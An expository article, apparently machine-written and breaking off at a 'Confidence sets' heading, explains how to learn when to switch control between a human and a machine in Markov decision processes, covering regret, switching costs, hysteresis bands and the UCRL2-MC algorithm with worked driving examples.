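# Learning switching policies between human and machine control in Markov decision processes

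## Background: decisions over many steps, shared control and regret

In a semi-autonomous car, either a person or software steers at any moment. The software may hold its lane well on an empty motorway but badly where roadworks hide the markings, while the person may be good at the roadworks but careless on the motorway. A *switching policy* is a rule for choosing, second by second, who steers next, based on the situation on the road and who was steering a moment ago. A driver needs time and attention to take the wheel, so a rule that swaps drivers every second could easily do worse than either driver alone.

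In *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022) show how an algorithm can learn from experience when to switch control between human and machine, and they prove a limit on how much performance is lost while it learns. They use *agent* to mean anyone, human or machine, who can have control at a step. Both the problem and the proof are based on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made over many steps.

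### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the task is in some *state* $s$, which for the car might be its lane, its speed and what lies ahead. The decision maker picks an *action* $a$, such as braking, and incurs a cost $c(s,a)$. The task then moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

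"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A modeller can still account for the past by including whatever matters about it in the state, but this increases the number of states, so a learner has more to find out.

An *episode* is one run of the task from a fresh start, such as a commute, and the *horizon* $L$ is its number of steps. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It can name a single action for each state and step, or it can give the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Probabilities suit people better, because the same driver at the same bend may brake only nine times out of ten.

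The *value function* of a policy is the cost that a decision maker who follows it should expect from step $t$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$:

$$V_t^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{L} c(s_\tau, a_\tau) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right].$$

The work on switching uses costs, so a low value is good here. Much of the literature, including *Open Problem* (Vakili, 2024), uses rewards instead and maximizes the value.

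If the transition probabilities are known, *backward induction* finds the best policy. The method starts at the end, where no cost remains, so $V^*_{L+1}(s) = 0$ for every state. It then works back one step at a time:

$$V_t^*(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}^*(s') \right].$$

The action that attains the minimum is the best one to take in state $s$ at step $t$.

In an invented example with two steps, a car starts on a clear road and can either keep its speed, at a cost of 0, or slow down, at a cost of 1 for lost time. If it keeps its speed, it has a 50% chance of being too close behind a truck at the second step. If it slows down, the chance is 10%. Being too close costs 10 whatever anyone does next, and a clear road adds no cost. The calculation works backward from the second-step values, which are 10 (too close) and 0 (clear). Keeping speed at the first step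 has an expected total cost of $0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$, and slowing down has an expected total cost of $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$. Slowing down is therefore the right choice, even though its immediate cost is higher.

Backward induction also takes far less computation than checking every policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$, and the recursion finds the best of them with roughly 2,000 multiplications.

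### Regret

None of this works without the transition probabilities. A learner that starts without them has to estimate them from what happens, and it sees only the consequences of the actions that it actually tries. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the resulting tension: exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn what they do, and exploitation means repeating the ones that already work well. Exploration costs something, and *regret* measures how much. If the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

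$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - V_1^{*}(s_1) \right],$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state. Each term is the extra expected cost of one episode compared with the best policy, and no term can be negative.

Regret measures a learner's performance against that of the best *policy*, so a crash that happens by bad luck under that policy adds nothing to regret. In the switching problem, the benchmark is the best switching policy for the agents as they are. If the driver and the software are both poor, a learner can have zero regret and a terrible safety record.

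A learner that never improves does worse than the best policy by about the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to $K$. If that amount is 3, its regret is $3K$ and its average loss per episode stays at 3. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than $K$, so that the average loss, $R(K)/K$, goes to zero. For example, if $R(K) \le 100\sqrt{K}$, the average loss is at most $100/\sqrt{K}$, which is 10 after a hundred episodes, 1 after ten thousand and 0.1 after a million.

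Vakili adds that the learner's policy converges in value to the best one. This is true on average, but a bad episode can still occur late in learning. Sublinear regret guarantees that bad episodes become rare. Since no term is negative, the number of episodes with a loss of at least $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed $R(K)/\varepsilon$. Under the bound above, at most 20,000 of the first million episodes (2%) can have a loss of 5 or more.

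The early episodes are another matter. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee across all finite-horizon MDPs of a given size. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and writing $|S|$ and $|A|$ for the numbers of states and actions, it is

$$\min\left\{ \sqrt{|S||A|L^3K},\; LK \right\}.$$

The first term is the familiar square root. The second is trivial, because if each step has a cost of at most 1, regret can't exceed $L$ per episode under any policy. The two terms are equal at $K = |S||A|L$, which is 10,000 episodes for a small task with 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. Before about that point, the worst-case bound guarantees nothing beyond the trivial limit. Because the bound matches a proven lower bound, no algorithm can fix this without further assumptions about the task.

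For this reason, Steier thinks regret is the wrong measure for some applications. A clinical trial cannot keep giving patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges, and the controller of an autonomous vehicle has to be reliable from the start. The second case includes a car that learns when to hand over to its driver.

### Why learning to defer is short-sighted

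Supervised *learning to defer* is a simpler, widely studied approach to dividing work between people and machines. A model handles some inputs itself and passes the rest to an expert. For example, it might read most X-rays and send the hard ones to a radiologist. A *deferral function* assigns each input to the model or an expert, and training weighs the errors each would make on that input against the cost of consulting them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering the joint training of the predictor and the deferral function, and Madras and colleagues with including the human expert's decisions in the cost. This cost is usually too hard to minimise directly, so the algorithms minimise a more tractable substitute.

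This is fine for X-rays, because the next patient's scan does not depend on who read the last one. On the road, the choice of who acts now changes the next state, and a rule that scores each decision on its own ignores that effect. In the truck example, suppose the software always keeps its speed and the human always slows down. A deferral rule based only on the current step picks the software, which has a cost of 0, over the human, who has a cost of 1. Over both steps, however, the total cost is 5 for the software and 2 for the human.

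Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) make this objection in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, calling existing methods myopic. In a hospital, deferring too late can do irreversible harm, and deferring too early adds to clinicians' workload. Their rule compares handing over now with handing over one step later, counting the deferrals likely to follow in either case. It therefore compares long-run values, much as backward induction does.

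Handovers are a second problem for one-at-a-time deferral. If passing control carries a penalty, the right choice depends on who already has it, and a classifier that receives only the current input can't take that into account. Two ways of dividing a drive may give the human the same total time at the wheel, one in a single stretch and the other in twenty fragments. Balazadeh and colleagues want an algorithm that chooses the single stretch when the results are otherwise equal, since each change of control adds to the person's mental load.

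### From adjustable autonomy to learned switching

Researchers in *adjustable autonomy* faced these difficulties well before learning to defer became popular. They study systems that vary how much they decide for themselves and transfer control to others, usually people, in key situations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) calls whether and when to transfer control "arguably the fundamental research problem" of the field. Earlier systems had used fairly simple tests, such as handing over control whenever the machine was uncertain or a mistake could do serious harm.

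Their test bed was the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for a research group. The first version learned from examples. Each assistant recorded about a dozen facts about a situation, asked its user what to do and whether it should decide such cases alone in future, and fitted two decision trees to the answers, one for what to do and one for when to hand over. Early tests looked promising, but assistants sometimes handed a decision to a user who never replied, which left everyone else waiting in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone, and one assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly,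 but the rule could not take account of previous or future delays.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with planning. A *transfer-of-control strategy* is a conditional sequence of handovers, such as asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the software decide. It can also include steps that allow more time, like postponing the meeting. They modelled the choice of strategy as an MDP with 2,800 states for each meeting, and gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty. The new system ran continuously for months and made thousands of decisions, which the researchers judged consistently sensible. When they raised the penalty for transferring control in experiments, the policies left more decisions with the software.

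However, the planner had to be given estimates of how likely a user was to answer within a certain time (the average response took five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device) and how good the user's decision would be compared with the software's. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes transfer-of-control strategies for current AI agents, to govern when they act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. The models behind these strategies would also need probabilities, either supplied by people or learned by the system, for what the agent's tools will do, whether an action is reversible and whether a human is available.

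By 2020 there were two attempts at the learning version. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) considered a machine that can operate at several levels of autonomy, from full manual control by a human to no human involvement. One of their examples is a car that asks the driver to take over when it can no longer detect the lane markings. The system learns how people respond at each level, including how often they approve, refuse or override its actions, and adjusts its level to reduce the total cost. It must get permission before trying a level that its current limits forbid. They analysed whether the system converges on the right level of autonomy, but did not bound its regret, which also counts the losses it incurs while learning.

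The other attempt did bound the regret. On 11 February 2020, Vahid Balazadeh, Abir De, Adish Singla and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez posted the first version of *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*. It considered one human and one machine, and assumed the machine's policy was known. If the human's policy is also known, the problem is ordinary planning, which backward induction solves. In practice, the probabilities with which a particular driver brakes or swerves are unknown. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps a range of plausible human policies, plans as if the most favourable one were true, and narrows the range as it observes the human's actions. Its total regret against the best switching policy is sublinear. The paper also included simulations of lane keeping and obstacle avoidance.

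Gomez-Rodriguez and Balazadeh Meresht presented the work under a new title at a 2021 workshop on human-AI collaboration, and the journal version followed in July 2022. By then the problem had broadened to teams with any number of agents, and the learner could start without knowing any agent's policy or how the environment responds to the agents' actions. The journal version also covers several teams at once. In a fleet of cars with different owners on similar roads, for example, data from one car about braking on a wet surface is useful for all of them, but driving habits have to be learned for each owner. To share knowledge of the environment without mixing in the owners' habits, Balazadeh and colleagues use a 2-layer MDP, which splits each step into the agent's choice of action and the environment's response, and an algorithm, UCRL2-MC, that tracks its uncertainty about each separately.

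The theory treats humans and machines alike, which makes it general but less realistic. An agent is any decision maker whose action probabilities depend on the current state, so the proof applies to a tired commuter as well as a lane-keeping controller if both fit that description. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment might have to model humans' slower reactions explicitly, and that letting the human operator switch control may sometimes help, but they leave both outside the scope of their work.

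## The switching model and the best rule when everything is known

Suppose that a planner knows how each agent behaves in every state and how the environment responds to every action. The planner then has nothing to learn and only has to work out which agent should act when. Balazadeh and colleagues model the task with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a team of agents. In a semi-autonomous car, the team is one human, H, and one machine, M. At step $t$, the switching policy chooses the agent in control, $d_t$, based on the state $s_t$ and the agent who acted last, $d_{t-1}$. Agent $d$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p_d(a \mid s)$, and the transition probabilities are $p(s' \mid s,a)$ as before.

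The switching policy cannot choose to brake. It can only give control to an agent who is likely to brake.

### The three costs

The total cost of one episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_e(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{L} c_c(d_t) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{L} c_x(d_t,d_{t-1}),$$

and the best switching policy is the one with the lowest expected total.

The *environment cost* $c_e(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of an action's effect on the task, such as lost time or a collision. It depends on the state and the action but not on who acts, so hard braking on an empty road has the same environment cost whether the human or the machine is driving. In this model, one agent can be better at the task than another only by picking good actions more often.

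The *control cost* $c_c(d_t)$ applies at every step when agent $d_t$ has control. Designers can adjust it to suit how much work an agent can reasonably do in a given application. Raising $c_c(H)$ shifts more of the driving to the machine.

The *switching cost* $c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})$ applies when control passes from one agent to another. The first argument is the new agent, so $c_x(H,M)$ is the cost of passing control from the machine to the human. The switching cost is zero when the same agent stays in control.

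Splitting the same amount of human driving into separate stretches raises the switching cost but not the control cost. If the human drives for 20 of the 60 steps in an episode, a single stretch in the middle requires 2 switches, while 20 separate steps require 40. At 0.5 per switch, the switching cost is 1 for the single stretch and 20 for the separate steps.

Adding the three costs makes sense only if they share a unit, so someone has to decide how many handovers are as bad as one minor collision. Balazadeh and colleagues leave this choice to the designer of each application. A switching policy is optimal only for the numbers the designer chose, so if $c_x$ is poorly chosen, the optimal policy will still be annoying to drive with.

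### Why the state must record who was last in control

Suppose two cars are at the same point on the same road, with the same number of steps left, and the human should drive the next step in both. The human is already driving the first car, but the machine is driving the second, so switching to the human adds a cost of $c_x(H,M)$. The two cars therefore have different expected costs from this point on.

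Heydari (2014), in *Feedback Solution to Optimal Switching Problems with Switching Cost*, made this point for physical systems that run in one of several modes at a time. Heydari's earlier methods had no penalty for switching and could change the mode at every sampling instant, which many real systems can't do. Adding a penalty solved that problem, but it also made the lowest achievable cost depend on the mode already in use, so the earlier methods no longer worked. Heydari compares the active mode to the position of the gear stick in a manual car, which is as much a part of the car's physical state as its speed.

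For shared control, the full state is therefore the pair $(s,d)$, where $d$ is the agent who acted at the previous step. The pair restores the Markov property because it contains everything that affects the next cost. An episode then needs a starting agent, $d_0$, as well as a starting state, because the first step may already involve a switch.

Storing one name in the state is enough only because $c_x$ is so simple. If the cost of taking over grew with the time since the human last drove, the state would also have to include that time, and the number of states would grow with the longest time it could record.

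### The augmented MDP and the 2-layer MDP

With the pair $(s,d)$ as the state, switching becomes an ordinary MDP in which the available "actions" are the agents. Choosing agent $d'$ in state $(s,d)$ leads to $(s',d')$ with probability

$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s,d') = \sum_{a} p_{d'}(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a),$$

and has an expected immediate cost of

$$\bar{c}(s,d,d') = \sum_a p_{d'}(a \mid s)\, c_e(s,a) + c_c(d') + c_x(d',d).$$

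Any standard method for MDPs can solve this *augmented MDP*. But both formulas sum over actions, and a learner that uses only the sums discards information about individual actions that it could have observed.

In the truck example, the chance of ending up too close was 50% for a car that kept its speed and 10% for one that slowed down. Suppose the human slows down nine times out of ten and the machine twice out of ten. The chance of ending up too close is then $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ with the human in control and $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.42$ with the machine.

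A learner in the augmented MDP estimates 0.14 and 0.42 directly, by counting how often each driver ends up too close. These figures are enough to choose between the two drivers, but they combine the effects of the driver's habits and the road, so 0.14 could also come from a worse driver on an easier road. If a new driver takes over, the learner can't reuse the figures and has to start counting again.

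Balazadeh and colleagues keep the two influences apart with the *2-layer MDP*, whose layers work as follows:

1. In the switching layer, the switching policy picks agent $d'$ in state $(s,d)$, at a cost of $c_c(d') + c_x(d',d)$. The agent then picks an action, which leads to the intermediate state $(s,a)$ with probability $p_{d'}(a \mid s)$.
2. In the action layer, the action has its effect, at a cost of $c_e(s,a)$. The task moves to $(s',d')$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$.

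The intermediate state records the agent's action. With that record, a learner can estimate how often each driver slows down and, separately, what happens when a car slows down. The outcome probabilities after slowing are the same for the human and the machine, so each time the machine slows, the outcome also improves the forecast for the human. If a new driver slows down half the time, the learner can combine that figure with its existing estimates for the road to get a forecast of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ without waiting for near misses.

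Modeling the agents and the environment separately can mean more unknown probabilities to learn. With 100 states, 5 actions and 2 agents, the augmented MDP has $2 \times 100 \times 99 = 19{,}800$ unknown probabilities. (Each distribution over next states has 99 free values, because its 100 probabilities must add up to 1.) The 2-layer MDP has $2 \times 100 \times 4 = 800$ for the agents and $100 \times 5 \times 99 = 49{,}500$ for the environment, more than twice as many in total. For a single team that never changes, it is not obvious that the extra detail is worthwhile. It helps when one agent is replaced, because a new human adds 9,900 unknowns in the augmented MDP and only 400 in the 2-layer MDP.

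If a planner already knows all the probabilities, each switching policy has the same expected cost under both descriptions, so the same policy is best under both.

### The backward recursion

Let $V_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode, when the state is $s$ and agent $d$ acted last. Let $W_t(s,d')$ be the expected cost of giving agent $d'$ control at step $t$ and switching optimally afterwards, leaving out the cost of any switch at step $t$ itself. Then

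$$W_t(s,d') = c_c(d') + \sum_{a} p_{d'}(a \mid s) \left[ c_e(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s',d') \right],$$

$$V_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \left[ c_x(d',d) + W_t(s,d') \right],$$

with $V_{L+1}(s,d) = 0$ for every state and agent. This is backward induction with agents in place of actions, so whichever agent attains the minimum should have control.

The next value, $V_{t+1}(s',d')$, depends on the agent chosen now, because $d'$ will be the previous controller at the next decision. The recursion therefore accounts for the switches that a choice is likely to lead to. For example, if the planner gives control to the machine just before a difficult junction, $W_t(s,M)$ includes the expected cost of passing control back.

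$W_t(s,d')$ does not depend on who was in control before step $t$. For a team of two, recording the last agent doubles the number of values a planner must store. But the sums over actions and next states, which are the hard part of the calculation, are the same whichever agent was last in control, so only the final comparison has to be done separately for each.

Balazadeh and colleagues prove a more general version of this recursion for a learner that has only a range of plausible values for each probability. If every range is a single number, their equation reduces to the one here.

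### The switching rule and the hysteresis band

With one human and one machine, the minimum is a choice between two numbers. If the machine has control, keeping it there costs $W_t(s,M)$, and handing over costs $W_t(s,H) + c_x(H,M)$. If the human has control, the alternatives are $W_t(s,H)$ and $W_t(s,M) + c_x(M,H)$. Rearranging gives the best rule:

- The machine hands over to the human when $W_t(s,M) - W_t(s,H) > c_x(H,M)$.
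- The human hands back to the machine when $W_t(s,H) - W_t(s,M) > c_x(M,H)$.
- Otherwise, control stays where it is.

The third case covers every state in which

$$-c_x(M,H) \;\le\; W_t(s,M) - W_t(s,H) \;\le\; c_x(H,M).$$

This range is the *hysteresis band*. Inside it, one agent may well be better than the other, but not by enough to pay for a switch. If each switch costs 2 and the machine's expected cost is 10 against the human's 9, a human driver should keep the wheel and so should a machine driver. (At the exact edge of the band, switching and staying cost the same.)

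If switching costs are zero, the band shrinks to a single point, and control at each step should go to whichever of the human or machine is better, however slightly. As the costs grow, the band widens until it covers every difference that can arise, at which point the best policy is never to switch.

It also follows that starting a step with the wrong driver can't add much to an episode's expected cost. As long as no switching cost is negative, $V_t(s,M)$ exceeds $V_t(s,H)$ by at most $c_x(H,M)$, because a planner who finds the machine in control can switch to the human at that cost and then continue as if the human had been driving. The same holds with $H$ and $M$ swapped.

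The two costs can differ. Taking the wheel probably demands more of a person than of a computer, so a designer might set $c_x(H,M)$ to 3 and $c_x(M,H)$ to 1. Control would then pass to the human only if the machine were worse by more than 3, and back to the machine if the human were worse by more than 1.

One of the costs can even be negative, for example to reward giving a tired driver a rest. *Dynamic programming for discrete-time finite horizon optimal switching problems* (Martyr, 2014) allows negative switching costs but requires a direct switch from one mode to another to cost less than going through a third. This also applies to switching to another mode and straight back, so every round trip must have a positive cost. With two agents, the band therefore has a positive width. If the round trip had a negative cost, a planner could keep lowering the total cost by swapping drivers back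 and forth, whatever happened on the road. With three or more agents, the requirement also removes any gain from passing control through an agent who isn't wanted.

Operations researchers found the same effect in queues. Lu and Serfozo (1984), in *M/M/1 Queueing Decision Processes with Monotone Hysteretic Optimal Policies*, studied a single-server queue in which a manager can change the rate of arrivals and the speed of service at a cost. They proved that, under certain conditions on the costs, the best service speed rises with the length of the queue but lags behind it, which confirmed a conjecture about ten years old. For example, a manager might speed up service when the queue reaches ten people and slow it down again only when the queue falls to four. Between those lengths, it is best to keep the current speed. *M/M/1 Queues with Switching Costs and Hysteretic Optimal Control* describes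 the effect as "a stickiness or resistance to change". Hipp and Holzbaur (1988), in *Decision Processes with Monotone Hysteretic Policies*, point out that policies with this structure are easier to compute and to put into use.

These results are more specific than the band and need more assumptions. The band is a range of differences in *expected cost*, and it follows from the recursion for any two agents. The thresholds of ten and four are *states*, which a manager can observe by counting people. The band translates into a rule such as "hand over when more than 30 cars per minute pass" only if the cost difference rises steadily with traffic. It may not, because a machine could be good on an empty road and in a slow jam but bad in between. Its band would then correspond to several separate ranges of traffic density.

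*Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (Xia and Yao, 2026) solves a case where simple thresholds are enough. The state is a quantity, such as a brand's goodwill, that drifts randomly but is always pulled towards a certain level. A firm can pay to raise that level by advertising more heavily, and switching can cost a different amount in each direction. For some parameters, it is best to start heavy advertising when goodwill rises to an upper threshold and stop when it falls to a lower one. For others, it is best to switch in one direction only, or to choose one mode at the start and keep it for ever. Which of these policies is best depends on the difference in profit between the two modes when each is run permanently.

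*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), which studies human override, compares future costs in the same way but also includes the probability that the human takes over without being asked.

### An example with clear and busy traffic

Traffic is either clear or busy, and at each step it stays the same with probability 0.9, whoever drives. A driver can follow the car in front closely or leave a gap. The environment cost is 10 for following closely in busy traffic and 0 otherwise. In busy traffic, the machine follows closely 40% of the time, so its expected environment cost there is 4 per step. The human always leaves a gap. The control cost is 1 per step for the human and 0 for the machine, and a switch in either direction costs 2.

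The human therefore costs 1 per step in any traffic, while the machine costs 0 in clear traffic and 4 in busy traffic. The best choice of driver depends on the traffic, the current driver and the number of steps left.

With one step left, $W$ is just the cost of that step. In clear traffic, the machine keeps control at a cost of 0. A human who has control also keeps it, at a cost of 1, because handing back would cost 2. In busy traffic, keeping the machine in control would cost 4, so it hands over to the human at a cost of $2 + 1 = 3$. A human who already has control keeps it, at a cost of 1.

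**Two steps left.** Each $W$ is now the cost of the present step plus the average of two of the values just found, weighted by the chance that traffic stays as it is or changes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
W(\text{clear}, M) &= 0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3 \\
W(\text{clear}, H) &= 1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2 \\
W(\text{busy}, M) &= 4 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 6.7 \\
W(\text{busy}, H) &= 1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2
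\end{aligned}
$$

In busy traffic the machine is worse by 4.7, far more than the cost of a switch, so control passes to the human, for a total of $2 + 2 = 4$. In clear traffic the human is worse by 1.7, which is inside the band, so the human keeps control.

**Three steps left.** The same calculation, using the values for two steps, gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
W(\text{clear}, M) &= 0 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.67 \\
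W(\text{clear}, H) &= 1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3 \\
W(\text{busy}, M) &= 4 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 7.63 \\
W(\text{busy}, H) &= 1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3
\end{aligned}
$$

In clear traffic, the human is now worse than the machine by 2.33. This gap is outside the band, so the human hands control back to the machine, for a total of $2 + 0.67 = 2.67$.

The table shows the lowest expected cost, $V$, and the best choice in each case.

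| Traffic | Last in control | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Machine | 0, keep | 0.3, keep | 0.67, keep |
| Clear | Human | 1, keep | 2, keep | 2.67, hand back |
| Busy | Machine | 3, hand over | 4, hand over | 5, hand over |
| Busy | Human | 1, keep | 2, keep | 3, keep |

In clear traffic, the human hands control back to the machine only when at least three steps remain, although the machine has the lower driving cost at every clear step. Handing back costs 2 and saves 1 for each clear step that follows, but if traffic turns busy, returning control to the human costs another 2. With two steps left, the expected saving is 1 now, plus a 90% chance of 1 more, minus a 10% chance of losing 2. That makes 1.7, which is less than the initial switching cost of 2. The expected saving rises to 2.33 with three steps left and stays at 2.6 with four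 or more.

Listing the three possible cases confirms the entry of 0.67 for a car that starts in clear traffic with the machine driving. With probability 0.81, traffic stays clear throughout and the cost is 0. With probability 0.09, traffic turns busy at the last step, and the cost is 3 for one switch and one step of human driving. With probability 0.10, it turns busy at the second step, and the cost is 4 for one switch and two steps of human driving. The average cost is $0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67$, compared with 1.12 if the machine drove all the way.

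In a long episode, whether the human should ever hand back depends on how long clear spells last. Switching to the machine and back to the human costs 4, and the machine saves 1 per clear step, so a clear spell has to last more than four steps on average. If traffic stays clear with probability $q$ at each step, the average spell is $1/(1-q)$ steps, and the break-even point is $q = 0.75$. At $q = 0.9$, the average spell is ten steps, and handing back is well worth it. If traffic changed half the time, the human should never hand back. A rule that always chose the driver with the lower cost at the current step would then switch every other step on average. It would cost an average of 1.5 per step, compared with 1 per step for leaving the human in charge.

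Near the end of an episode, the combined cost of switching control and switching it back matters less, because the second switch may never happen. Suppose the same total of 4 consists of 3 for handing control to the human and 1 for handing it back to the machine. The human then hands control back in clear traffic with only two steps left, because the expected saving is 1.6 and the switching cost is 1.

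In this example, the planner has to look ahead only because switching has a cost. Neither driver can influence the traffic, so with no switching cost, the planner could choose the driver with the lower cost at each step. In the truck example, the driver's action changes the chance of trouble at the next step, so the planner has to look ahead even with no switching cost.

### Options that can be interrupted

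Reinforcement learning already had a way to describe decisions about who or what should be in control for a while. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an *option* as a course of action that can last many steps. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and ends when the door is open.

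In the basic version, an option runs until it ends by itself. Sutton and colleagues instead let the planner reconsider at every step. The planner compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and interrupts the option if continuing is worth less. They proved that the resulting behaviour is never worse than the original plan, and is strictly better from any starting point that has some chance of leading to an interruption.

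They tested this on a navigation task with seven landmarks, each with a controller that heads straight for it. A traveller who has to reach each landmark before choosing the next one needs 600 steps to reach the goal. A traveller who can interrupt a controller and switch to another before reaching the landmark can cut corners and needs 474 steps. The best possible route, which ignores the landmarks, takes 425.

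This becomes shared control if "the human drives" and "the machine drives" are two options that can start in any state and be interrupted at every step. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) uses this setup. Its *triage policy* chooses between the human and the machine by comparing the expected cost of each, including the control cost. It needs no separate termination condition, since an agent's turn ends as soon as that agent is no longer the better choice.

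Their comparison includes no switching cost, and neither does the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues, so both correspond to a hysteresis band of zero width. This is reasonable for a robot that loses nothing by changing its target, but the guarantee that interruptions never hurt depends on there being no switching cost. If each interruption has a switching cost of 2 and the comparison ignores it, an interruption that gains 1 on the road makes the episode worse by 1 overall.

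A later paper on options, *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), subtracts a *deliberation cost* from the reward whenever the learner changes to a new option, and shows that the result is still a single MDP. This penalty is the closest counterpart to $c_x$ in the options literature. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) learns the size of the penalty instead of fixing it, and lets it depend on both the state and the current option. That seems sensible for a program that is choosing among its own skills. It is harder to justify when $c_x$ stands for the strain on a driver, because a penalty that an algorithm adjusts to improve its own results may not reflect how hard the handover was for the driver.

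Balazadeh and colleagues accept that each agent's policy is mathematically an option, but think the two differ in purpose. Options usually correspond to subtasks, such as reaching a doorway, and much of the research on them is about learning good ones. A human driver is not a specialist in one part of the journey, and the designer of the switching policy cannot redesign the driver. Straitouri and colleagues take an intermediate approach, training the machine to complement a human whose policy stays fixed.

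### Lazy-MDPs

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) instead studies when it is worth acting at all. In its model, a default policy chooses the action unless the learner steps in, and the learner receives a penalty $\eta$ for every step at which it does. Leaving the choice to the default policy is called the "lazy action" and carries no penalty. The default can be an existing controller, a human or even random choice.

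The best rule depends on what Jacq and colleagues call the *lazy-gap*. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing optimally, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the default policy, the lazy-gap is

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

$G(s)$ measures how much the learner gains by choosing the best action itself instead of accepting the default policy's action. (Values here are based on rewards, so higher is better.) The learner should step in only when $G(s) > \eta$. The main aim is to make learned behaviour easier to interpret, since the states in which the learner steps in despite the penalty are the ones where the decision matters. In experiments on Atari games, learners came close to a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, and sometimes beat it, while taking control in only some of the states. This worked even when the default policy was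 random.

Like the switching rule, this rule compares a difference in value with a charge. However, $\eta$ applies to every step of control, so it corresponds to the control cost $c_c$, not $c_x$. Ten steps of control incur a total charge of $10\eta$ whether the learner takes them in one stretch or on ten separate occasions. The rule has a single threshold, whoever acted last. In the clear and busy traffic example, a rule of this kind would return control to the machine as soon as the road cleared, even for the last step of the journey.

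A lazy-MDP also assumes that whoever steps in will take the best action, which is why its formula has a maximum where the switching model has an average. This assumption is reasonable if the learner is a program that chooses its own actions, but a human driver has both good and bad habits. In the truck example, the best action is to slow down. A planner who assumed that the human would always do so would estimate a 10% chance of ending up too close, but the chance is 14% for a driver who slows down nine times out of ten.

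## Learning to switch when the agents' policies are unknown

When a customer buys a semi-autonomous car, the manufacturer does not know how often that person brakes, swerves or follows too closely. Balazadeh and colleagues designed UCRL2-MC to learn this while the car is in use. It adapts UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) developed in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* for any MDP with finitely many states and actions. "MC" stands for "multiple confidence sets", with one family for the agents and another for the environment.

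Before each episode, the algorithm makes estimates from the records of all earlier episodes, calculates how wrong those estimates could be, and plans a switching policy. The car follows that policy for the whole episode, and the algorithm adds the new data to its records.

### Counts and estimates

Before episode $k$, the records contain four kinds of counts:

- $N_k(s,d)$, the number of times agent $d$ had control in state $s$
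- $N_k(s,d,a)$, the number of those times that the agent took action $a$
- $N'_k(s,a)$, the number of times that anyone took action $a$ in state $s$
- $N'_k(s,a,s')$, the number of those times that the next state was $s'$

The estimates are simple proportions:

$$\hat{p}_d(a \mid s) = \frac{N_k(s,d,a)}{N_k(s,d)}, \qquad \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N'_k(s,a,s')}{N'_k(s,a)}.$$

If the human has driven 40 times in some state and slowed down 36 times, the estimated probability of slowing down there is 0.9. Where there are no data, the algorithm gives every action or next state the same probability. This choice doesn't affect the plan, because without data the algorithm treats every other distribution as equally plausible.

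### Confidence sets

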